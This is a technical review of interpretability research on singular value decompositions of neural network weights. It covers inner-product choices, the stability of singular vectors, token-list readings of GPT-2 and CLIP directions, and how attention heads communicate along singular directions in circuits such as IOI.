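Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive an inner product from the unembedding matrix. They start from the model's last step, in which the logit of a token y is the dot product of the final vector λ with the token's unembedding vector γ(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves all the logits, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The loss therefore gives no reason to compare two unembedding vectors by their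 ordinary dot product. This is not an exact symmetry of the architecture, because a standard transformer has no layer between its final normalisation and its unembedding that could apply an arbitrary invertible matrix to λ.

To choose among the possible inner products, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. A word's language and its gender can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The direction of a concept is the average difference between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". They also assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. These requirements lead to a family of inner products, from which they use

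⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding. It measures a difference between two words relative to how much the whole vocabulary varies in that direction. It is also independent of A, because Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and the extra factors cancel.

Perpendicularity does not determine a unique inner product. In d dimensions, an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and perpendicularity fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the remaining d and set them to the simplest values.

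Park and colleagues tested the result on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also added the male-to-female direction, converted by Cov(γ)⁻¹, to the final vector for prompts such as "Long live the". This raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the score of "King" relative to "king".

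The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it largely follows from the finding that the concepts are perpendicular. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹u to λ changes the difference between two tokens' logits by exactly the causal inner product of u with the difference between the tokens' vectors. So if the directions for gender and capitalisation are perpendicular under this inner product, steering along one must leave the other unchanged.

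### Objections to the causal inner product

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this finding may itself be an artefact of whitening. They repeated the experiments from a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts in the model Gemma-2B. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, such as one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", showed the same pattern as real ones. Animal categories also showed it when the researchers used a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

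If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented set of categories would then pass the test. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has dimensions, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are still nearly perpendicular.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) answers part of this objection with a better baseline. In Gemma 2B, the difference between a concept and its parent category was nearly perpendicular to the parent. Shuffling the parents changed the result substantially, so the geometry carries some information about real hierarchies. But the researchers' conclusions held with and without whitening, so they are not specific evidence for the causal inner product.

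Tests of whether whitening is useful give mixed results:

- Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, used it to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The real matrix beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the fake one did so in 51.0%.
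- *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that whitening lowered the correlation between word embeddings and human ratings of the words by about 20%. The explanation it offers is that people's judgements draw on overlaps between qualities, which whitening removes.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a result in favour. A sparse autoencoder trained on the unembedding matrix found no coherent features unless the researchers whitened the matrix first.

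The control in *Concepts Whisper* is the most informative of these because it separates the effect of the covariance matrix's directions from the general effect of shrinking large components, but it covers only one task.

All three original authors have since moved away from a single fixed inner product. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), the distance between two final vectors depends on how much the resulting predictions differ. For a small step δ, the squared length is proportional to δᵀCov(γ | λ)δ, where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. If all tokens were equally likely, this would be the plain Cov(γ) of the earlier proposal. When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, most steps have almost no length, because they barely change the prediction. Steering experiments on Gemma-3-4B support the idea, since a method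 that followed this changing geometry disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens less than simply adding a direction did.

A single SVD cannot use a length that changes with every context. Both proposals also concern the final vector, and the 2023 paper leaves weights and intermediate layers to future work. Using the causal inner product to decompose an OV matrix in an early layer therefore relies on a guess about how later layers use the head's output.

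The ordinary inner product may also work better than the argument from the loss suggests. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under this inner product. It is a reasonable default for weight matrices with the gains folded in. But if a singular vector changes greatly under another plausible measure of length, its direction depends as much on the measure as on the weights.

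### Signs and near-ties

Even with the inner products fixed, the SVD does not fully determine the singular vectors. Reversing both vectors in a term leaves the term unchanged, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ. Software may return either version, so the sign of an individual singular vector is arbitrary. Only the relative sign of u and v is meaningful, because it determines which output direction goes with which input direction.

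If two singular values are equal, say σ₁ = σ₂, we can also rotate v₁ and v₂ by any angle within their plane, and u₁ and u₂ by the same angle within theirs, without changing the sum of the two terms. The matrix therefore determines the two planes but not the individual vectors within them.

Exact ties are rare in trained networks. When two singular values are merely close, the vectors are unique, but a small change to the matrix can turn them a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) give in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, adding a symmetric matrix E to a symmetric matrix turns the eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ by an angle θ, where

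sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and the denominator is the spectral gap, the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. For example, the matrix diag(1 + g, 1) has gap g, and changing both of its off-diagonal zeros to 0.01 gives ‖E‖ = 0.01.

| Gap g | Actual rotation of the top eigenvector | Largest rotation the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3° | 0.6° |
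| 0.1 | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 0.01 | 31.7° | no limit |

The eigenvectors here are also singular vectors because the matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues. For general matrices, Yu and colleagues give a similar bound that depends on the gaps between squared singular values. These bounds cover the worst case, and Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, prove a tighter bound for perturbations unrelated to the original matrix.

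A spectrum can look well spaced on a logarithmic plot and still have small gaps. Suppose the 64 nonzero singular values of an OV matrix fall from 10 to 0.6 in equal logarithmic steps. Each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap is 0.44 at the top and only 0.03 at the bottom. A perturbation of size 0.05 would turn the top singular vector only moderately but could thoroughly mix the last few. Rounding the weights or training for a few more steps could cause such a perturbation. Principal components also shift when the sample of text changes.

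When several singular values are close together, the space spanned by their singular vectors is more stable than the individual vectors, because its stability depends on the gap between that group of values and the rest. A researcher who finds no theme in one vector of a near-tied pair may therefore have looked at an arbitrary mixture of two meaningful directions. It makes more sense to study such vectors together.

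### Decomposing a head's factors separately

The SVD of any single factor is arbitrary because the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Suppose a head has W_Q = diag(3, 1) and W_K equal to the identity. Multiplying the second query coordinate by 6 and dividing the second key coordinate by 6 gives W_Q = diag(3, 6) and W_K = diag(1, 1/6). The product W_QᵀW_K is still diag(3, 1), so every attention score stays the same, but the top right singular vector of W_Q changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

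Without rotary encoding, a suitable change of head coordinates can give a full-rank W_Q any positive singular values and make its right singular vectors any orthonormal basis of the space it reads. Only that space is independent of the head coordinates. The same is true for W_K and W_V, and for the space W_O writes to.

Weight decay may narrow this freedom during training. It tends to reduce the sum of the squared entries of W_Q and W_K, which is smallest for a given QK matrix when each matrix's singular values are the square roots of the QK matrix's. The right singular vectors of W_Q then match the left singular vectors of the QK matrix. But a trained model may not have reached this balance, and decomposing the QK matrix itself avoids the problem.

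The arbitrary choice of coordinates can have practical consequences. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys based on the cosines between them. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can have different cosines, so KeyDiff can discard different tokens from each. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the difference between two keys by (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries q. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the head.

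Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that researchers should show that this geometry recurs across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from it.

With rotary encoding, even the QK product depends on the distance between tokens. At a distance of Δ tokens it is W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, where R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance, so each distance has its own SVD. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) summarises these matrices in one number, ρ, which is the average squared size of the change that the rotation makes to the QK matrix, relative to the squared size of the unrotated matrix. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower ρ tended to score higher on induction, which is continuing a repeated passage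 by finding what followed the current token earlier (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74).

An invariant computed without data can therefore carry information about what a head does. But adding the same amount to all the scores from one position can change ρ without changing the attention pattern, which depends only on differences between those scores. So ρ depends partly on components the head does not use, which Bento expects weight decay to keep small.

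## Can people read the singular vectors of weight matrices?

People can name a theme for many singular vectors, especially in the later layers of language models. But other directions in the same part of the residual stream might be just as readable.

### From a singular vector to a list of words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a simple way to read a weight matrix without running the model:

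1. Compute the SVD of an OV matrix or of one of an MLP's two matrices.
2. Pick a singular vector that lies in the residual stream. For an MLP's input matrix, this is a direction the layer reads. For the output matrix, it is a direction the layer writes. An OV matrix has both.
3. Multiply the vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and judge whether they share a theme.

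Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, each vector gives two lists, one from each end of the ranking. Millidge and Black found that the two lists often covered different aspects of one subject, and sometimes opposites such as fire and ice.

Most of the work used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In one head near the end of the model, the words for the second singular vector were about writing, those for the fifth and sixth were about journals and newspapers, and those for the seventh were about social media, particularly Twitter. The vectors of another head in the same layer were about places, except for one about operating systems. A third head had no overall subject but had separate vectors for frost, rain, killing and animals. The MLP matrices covered a wider mixture of subjects than most heads, and their vectors stayed readable further down the spectrum.

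### How many vectors have a theme?

Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, taking the first 40 from the MLP input matrix in each of the 24 layers. They counted a direction as readable if about 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme, and they rejected lists with two clear themes. The share of readable directions rose almost steadily with depth.

This took about six hours, and Millidge and Black estimated that labelling the attention heads as well would take another 100. They therefore used GPT-3 to propose themes for the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, then used a second prompt to check whether each theme fitted the list. They counted a direction as readable only if it passed both steps. The readable share rose from roughly 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. They found no themes when they applied the same projection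 to random Gaussian matrices.

These percentages are rough. Millidge and Black judged their own lists and do not report mixing in lists from other directions to check their judgments. GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt.

The two methods also gave different results for how readability changes along the spectrum. In the hand labels, the first vector was usually unreadable, the next ones were the most readable, and readability then declined. GPT-3 labelled about 70–80% of vectors readable at every position up to the 30th. The prompt may explain part of the difference. Its first example was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, with the answer that most of them were prepositions. This example prompted GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the human labellers rejected. The prompt does not explain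 why GPT-3's labels showed no decline at later positions.

### Where the method fails

The first singular vector, which has the largest singular value, mostly tracks how common tokens are. Its ranking usually has the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other. It is therefore often the least useful singular vector for understanding what a particular layer does.

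QK matrices produced no readable lists. Millidge and Black suggest that attention often depends on grammar or position rather than meaning. For example, a head that looks for whatever followed the current token earlier in the text does the same thing for every token, so no list of words would describe it.

The lists also capture only part of each direction. Millidge and Black built a search tool that turns a set of words into a vector and looks for similar singular vectors. When they gave it a singular vector's top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, so only about a quarter of the singular vector's squared length lies along the direction those tokens define.

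Another weakness is that they ignored LayerNorm, although a reading matrix has a well-defined SVD only after LayerNorm's gains have been folded into it. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which implements the method, warns that the default settings do not reproduce the original results very well. It also warns that results differ between computing devices, as one might expect when singular values are close.

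Millidge and Black also deleted single terms σuvᵀ from a matrix to test whether the readable directions affect behaviour. They used a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting a head's fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" more than deleting the head's other vectors did, while deleting its ice vector raised that log-probability.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. For an input x, the term adds σ(v·x)u to the residual stream. Ignoring later layers and the final normalisation, this changes the logit of a token with unembedding vector γ by σ(v·x)(u·γ). "Fire" is at the top of the list because its u·γ is large, so deleting the term must affect "fire" more than most other words unless v·x is close to zero. Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attribute to similar processing in many other layers.

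### Readable dimensions from word counts

An SVD can produce readable lists without any neural network. Latent semantic analysis, a technique from the late 1980s for searching documents, starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, gives very common words less weight, and then computes the SVD. If some documents contain "judge" and "court" while others contain "puppy" and "kitten", the leading singular vectors separate legal words from animal words. These vectors only summarise which words occur together.

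*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) applied the SVD to word vectors from fastText, a shallow model that learns from which words appear near each other. The vectors that language models assign to tokens reflect similar statistics. The paper described each component by the words that ranked highest and lowest on it, much as Millidge and Black later did for weight matrices.

The themes in the GPT-2 lists may therefore come from the unembedding matrix. Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that gives "puppy" a high score will probably give "kitten" a high score too. A singular vector only has to point roughly towards a cluster of related tokens for its list to look meaningful.

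Better tests of readability would make comparisons fairer, though they would not settle the question. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes the word intrusion test. People see six words, five of which should be related, and try to pick out the sixth. If the list has no theme, they should succeed about one time in six. Sungjoon Park and colleagues used this test on word vectors that they had rotated to make the dimensions more readable. The test gives a numerical score, and researchers can apply it in the same way to singular vectors and control directions.

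### A stronger control than a random matrix

A Gaussian matrix is a weak control because it differs from a trained matrix in two ways. A trained OV matrix in GPT-2 medium writes to a particular 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional residual stream, and its singular vectors form a particular set of axes within that subspace. A Gaussian matrix of the same rank has a random subspace and random axes. If its lists have no themes, that may show only that training produced a meaningful subspace.

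A better control would keep the subspace and change the axes. For a head with output directions u₁ to u₆₄, a researcher would draw a random 64 by 64 rotation Q and form new directions

u′ⱼ = Qⱼ₁u₁ + Qⱼ₂u₂ + … + Qⱼ₆₄u₆₄.

The rotated directions span the same space as the singular vectors. Judges would then see token lists from both sets without knowing which was which. If the judges found the rotated directions equally readable, the themes would belong to the subspace and not to the singular vectors.

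The outcome is hard to guess. Suppose "puppy" scores 10 along u₁ and 0 along u₂, while "court" scores 0 and 10. Both words score about 7.1 along a direction halfway between u₁ and u₂, so the list mixes animals with law and a judge would reject it. But in the head that deals with places, almost any mixture of its vectors might still produce a list of places. Many of the heads that Millidge and Black describe have a similarly broad subject.

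For MLP matrices, the researcher would have to limit the rotation to a subset, such as the first 40 singular vectors. The right singular vectors of an MLP input matrix together span nearly the whole residual stream, so rotating all of them would give random directions, much like those from a Gaussian matrix.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for token projections of singular vectors. It would require no new theory and little computing.

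Judging whether a direction is readable might not require humans. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measures the kurtosis of a direction's token scores, which is high when the direction affects a few tokens strongly and the rest very little. The paper compares neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B. In a newer OLMo model, the neurons' kurtosis started close to that of a normal distribution and rose sharply early in training. However, training also changes the unembedding matrix, so the rise does not show whether the structure came from that matrix or from the neurons' weights.

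Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis to search for readable directions. Their method, ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector and looks for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It runs this search 50 times, each time ignoring the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis in earlier searches. To test a direction's description, they had a language model write texts that matched it and texts that did not, and checked whether the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of the descriptions passed in one layer and 58% in another, compared with chance levels of 25% and 20%.

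Token lists can therefore help predict what a neuron responds to, although the descriptions were also based on texts that activated it. High kurtosis is not enough, since FastICA, a standard algorithm that also searches for high-kurtosis directions, did no better than chance in a test on Gemma 2. Avrahamy and colleagues did not test singular vectors, and their method, unlike the SVD, chose directions for readability. But researchers could use their measure to compare a head's singular vectors with thousands of random rotations in the same subspace.

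### Singular vectors of image filters

About three months before Millidge and Black's results, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to convolutional networks, long the standard networks for images, in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. Its weights form a four-dimensional array, so researchers must first turn them into a matrix.

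A convolutional layer can be written as a matrix in more than one way. Praggastis and colleagues write each filter as one row, so the right singular vectors are patterns within a patch. The alternative is a much larger matrix that repeats the filters at every position in the image. For the second layer of VGG-16, an image network, the first matrix has 64 singular values and the second has about 3.2 million. Both matrices compute the same convolution, but they have different singular vectors. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the smaller matrix because it treats every patch alike and because its spectrum predicted test accuracy better across three families of networks.

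Praggastis and colleagues studied singular vectors in image networks, which have no unembedding matrix to turn directions into words. They generated images that produced the strongest response along a singular vector and compared them with real images that did the same. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, one singular vector responded to large black areas, especially just to the left of a white stroke. In a later layer, the images generated for the vectors with the two largest singular values showed shapes like an S-curve and a figure eight. In VGG-16, the images for vectors associated with living things had softer edges than those for vectors associated with vehicles.

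These examples are suggestive, but the study did not score readability or compare the singular vectors with random directions. Bau and colleagues found that neurons match human concepts better than random rotations do. Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that singular vectors are still worth studying, because signals along those with the largest singular values are the most likely to survive the next nonlinear function.

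Davis Brown, one of the researchers, later compared the VGG-16 results with those for GPT-2. In both models, the first singular vector was less readable than the others. In VGG-16 it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture common to many kinds of image, much as GPT-2's first vector tracks common words. The singular directions seemed to Brown "at times more interpretable than neurons", a more modest claim than Millidge and Black's.

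### Describing directions in CLIP with several concepts

CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, so researchers can describe a direction in its image encoder with any phrase. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this to interpret the OV matrices in the last four layers of a large CLIP model, which have 4,096 singular vectors in total. Unlike Millidge and Black, the researchers first fold the normalisation gains into the matrices and remove the all-ones direction.

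They then project each singular vector into the shared space. They subtract the average image vector from the singular vectors and the average text vector from the concepts, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of this space. The average image vector comes from a dataset of about 12 million images, although they call the method data-free.

The nearest phrases alone can give an incomplete description. If a direction represents a red apple and the list of concepts contains only "red" and "apple", neither is sufficient. The researchers therefore express each vector as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. Their algorithm, COMP, works as follows:

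1. Choose the concept most similar to the vector.
2. Find the positive weights with which the chosen concepts best reproduce the vector, and subtract the result. What is left is the residual r.
3. Give every remaining concept γ the score r·γ + λ × (its average similarity to the concepts already chosen), and add the one with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the description has the desired number of concepts, usually five.

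With λ = 0, the algorithm chooses concepts only by how well they reproduce the vector. A larger λ favours concepts that belong together, and the main examples use 0.3. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. The algorithm described one vector in the last layer as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". For another vector, three layers earlier, it combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that the vector represents pairs.

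A language model rated the readability of each description from 1 to 5, based on how well its concepts fitted together. The researchers measured accuracy as the cosine similarity between the singular vector and its reconstruction. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent descriptions but poor reconstructions, while the algorithm with λ = 0 reconstructed the vectors well from less coherent concepts. COMP offered the best compromise between coherence and accuracy. Replacing all the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions barely reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying images.

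The coherence ratings are weak evidence about the singular vectors, because COMP searches a very large pool for concepts that fit together. A second model found that the images most similar to each singular vector generally matched the descriptions. But CLIP's training places matching images and phrases close together, so images and phrases near any direction should tend to agree. Neither test compared the singular vectors with rotated directions from the same head.

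Both readability and accuracy improved towards the last layer. The researchers suggest this is because earlier layers may represent simpler visual properties that ConceptNet has few words for, and because the projection into the shared space is designed for the residual stream at the end of the network. The second reason may also apply to GPT-2. Its unembedding matrix normally acts only on the final residual stream, so early singular vectors may seem less readable partly because this matrix is not suited to interpreting them.

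### Editing CLIP according to the labels

If the descriptions are accurate, they should predict what happens when someone changes the corresponding singular values. One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. A language model used the descriptions to pick out the singular vectors related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. In other tests, the researchers strengthened the vectors whose concepts were relevant to a classification task and weakened the rest.

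| Accuracy on | Unedited | Random edits | Edits based on the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all pictures | 73.5% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst combination of bird and background | 47.9% | 45.1% | 70.6% |
| Flower species | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft models | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

Editing the model to remove violent, sexual and other unsafe content had little effect. Given an unsafe caption, the edited model found the matching safe image among its top ten results 29.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% before. Its success rate at finding safe captions for unsafe images rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3% on the two tasks.

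The Waterbirds result is the best evidence in this line of work that readable labels carry information about function. The labels came from the weights, the edit had the predicted effect, and deleting the same number of random singular values slightly reduced accuracy. However, most of the gain may not depend on singular vectors. Removing whole attention heads that an older method, TextSpan, had linked to backgrounds achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement, raising accuracy on the worst combination to 68.0%. Choosing individual singular vectors added a further 2.6 percentage points. Labeling and deleting rotated directions within the same heads would test whether even this smaller gain depends on the SVD's choice of axes.

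## Do attention heads work along their singular vectors?

A few well-studied attention heads in small language models work at least partly along their singular vectors. One or several singular directions carry much of the signal that one head passes to another, and changing them changes the model's behaviour. Most of the experiments do not compare singular vectors with rotated directions in the same subspace, so they show that these directions matter, but rarely that the SVD's axes are better than other axes in the same subspace.

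### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

One simple thing a head can do is raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues look for this kind of copying in the weights alone. They follow the path from the embedding matrix W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, through the head's OV matrix to the unembedding matrix W_U:

M = W_U W_OV W_E.

The entry of M in row i and column j is how much attending to token j raises the logit of token i, ignoring normalisation and all other layers. In GPT-2 small, M has about 2.5 billion entries but at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, because the path runs through the head's 64 dimensions.

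An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. A common copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1. The rows and columns of M both correspond to tokens, so the score does not depend on the coordinates or the scale of the residual stream.

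The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, so a positive score means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit on average. Individual tokens can behave differently. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens and M has rows (−1, 2) and (−4, 5), the eigenvalues are 1 and 3, which gives the highest possible score. Yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1. This happens because the eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, 2), are far from perpendicular. The first token is 2(1, 1) − (1, 2), and M triples the part that is subtracted. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

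The score is also less reliable in later layers, where the vector a head reads is no longer the token's original embedding. A test on real inputs avoids this problem. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix and checks whether the attended token scores highest. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Talking Heads* (2024) that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) passed this test every time.

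### How one head writes for another

Many heads affect the output indirectly, by changing what later heads do. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, duplicate-token heads detect that a name has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Mover heads, including 9.9, then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score to measure from the weights how strongly one head can affect another:

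C = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖).

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is a matrix that the later head applies to its input, such as its QK matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrices are arranged so that the output of W₁ feeds into W₂. When Merullo and colleagues applied the score to whole heads in GPT-2 small, pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

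Replacing W₁ with a single term of its SVD made the pattern much clearer. A single term's score depends only on how strongly W₂ responds to the term's output direction, not on the term's singular value. A random direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream would score about 0.04. One term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's 64 terms. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that fed into the inhibition heads. However, the method found no such outlier between a previous-token head and an induction head, which reads the previous-token head's output through its keys.

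These outliers are good evidence for the SVD's choice of axes. The squared scores of any 64 perpendicular directions that span a head's output space add up to the same total, so a random rotation would spread one outlier across all 64 directions. The singular vectors are computed from one head's weights, yet one of them scores far higher than the rest when tested against another head's weights.

### Editing the inhibition signal

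To test whether the dominant terms affect behaviour, Merullo and colleagues measured the difference between head 9.9's attention to the correct name and its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Setting the dominant singular value of a single inhibition head to zero generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, but doing so in head 7.3 had little effect.

A more demanding test kept only one term in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the dominant term, and to 0.04 when it was the term with the largest singular value. One well-chosen direction per head therefore preserved nearly half of the effect, but the rest depended on other directions.

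The researchers also replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its dominant direction. They used 200 prompts, half of which mentioned the correct name first. A vector pointing one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and a vector pointing the opposite way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The direction therefore encodes a position in the text rather than a particular name. Random heads and terms with other functions did not have this effect.

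Intervening on a subspace can mislead by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the activations along the inhibition directions between nearly identical prompts. This reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 97.5% and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A single direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose reduced the gap by 111.5% and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases. The directions taken from the weights came fairly close without optimisation, although there were several of them rather than one.

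The same directions matter in a task that lists some objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and asks for the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the activations along three inhibition directions together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to different positions in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

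Moving the activations to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The result shows that these directions control which item the model retrieves. However, the method does not give the model a way to find the answer itself, because the researchers had to know the answer's position to choose the region.

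Merullo and colleagues chose most of these heads because earlier experiments had identified them. They also searched the weights for new connections to head 9.9 and found head 8.3, which attends from a verb to nouns that suit it, for example from "eating" to "pork". Deleting head 8.3's most strongly connected term changed the inhibition effect by less than 0.01, and adding the term's output direction to the residual stream had inconsistent effects on ordinary text. A high composition score shows that one head can influence another, but not when it does.

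The pattern may not be unique to GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from EleutherAI, a single term also dominated the signal from an inhibition head to a mover head.

### Attention scores as sums of a few terms

The composition score uses only weights, so it cannot show which directions a head uses on a particular input. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split individual attention scores instead. If x and y are the stream vectors at the attending and attended positions, and W is the QK matrix, then

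xᵀWy = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

A term is large only if both vectors have sizeable components along its pair of singular vectors. The decomposition is sparse if a few terms account for most of the score.

Because some terms are negative, Franco and Crovella need a rule for deciding which ones matter. They set aside the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or less and keep the remaining terms, which are the largest positive ones. Here is an invented head with four terms:

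| Term | σ | x·u | v·y | Contribution | Average for other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 14.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Terms 1 and 4 add up to −0.8, so the rule drops them, even though one of them has the largest singular value. Terms 2 and 3 remain, and their sum of 15.0 is close to the full score of 14.2.

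But term 2 raises every token's score by about the same amount. Attention depends only on differences between scores, so this term does not explain why the head attends to this token rather than another. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) therefore decomposes relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In the example, relative attention is 8.2, and term 3 alone accounts for it.

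In GPT-2 small, the 2024 version of the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The number depended on the head's function. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one term, while inhibition head 8.6 regularly used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, presumably because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many directions. The counts were also small on ordinary text, not just on IOI sentences.

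A small count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule tends to select small sets. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the rule would keep about four when their total was one standard deviation above zero, and about nine when it was two. Comparing the result with other bases is more informative. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) report in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that the sparsity disappears in Pythia-160M when they randomly rotate the singular vectors.

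The selected directions can also be interpretable, even though token lists revealed no themes in QK matrices. Franco and Crovella took the 12 terms that head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's stream vector lay in the span of the terms' right singular vectors. This measure cleanly separated the names in the IOI sentences from the other words.

### Tracing a circuit from one run

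Once a few terms account for a head's attention, a researcher can look for the earlier heads that wrote along their directions. Franco and Crovella do this as follows:

1. Start with a head that places more than half of its attention on one token, and select the terms that carry the score.
2. Add up the components of each earlier head's output along those terms' directions, weighting each by √σₖ. Do this separately for the attending and the attended position.
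3. For each position, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total.
4. Repeat the procedure for each of those heads that also places more than half of its attention on one token.

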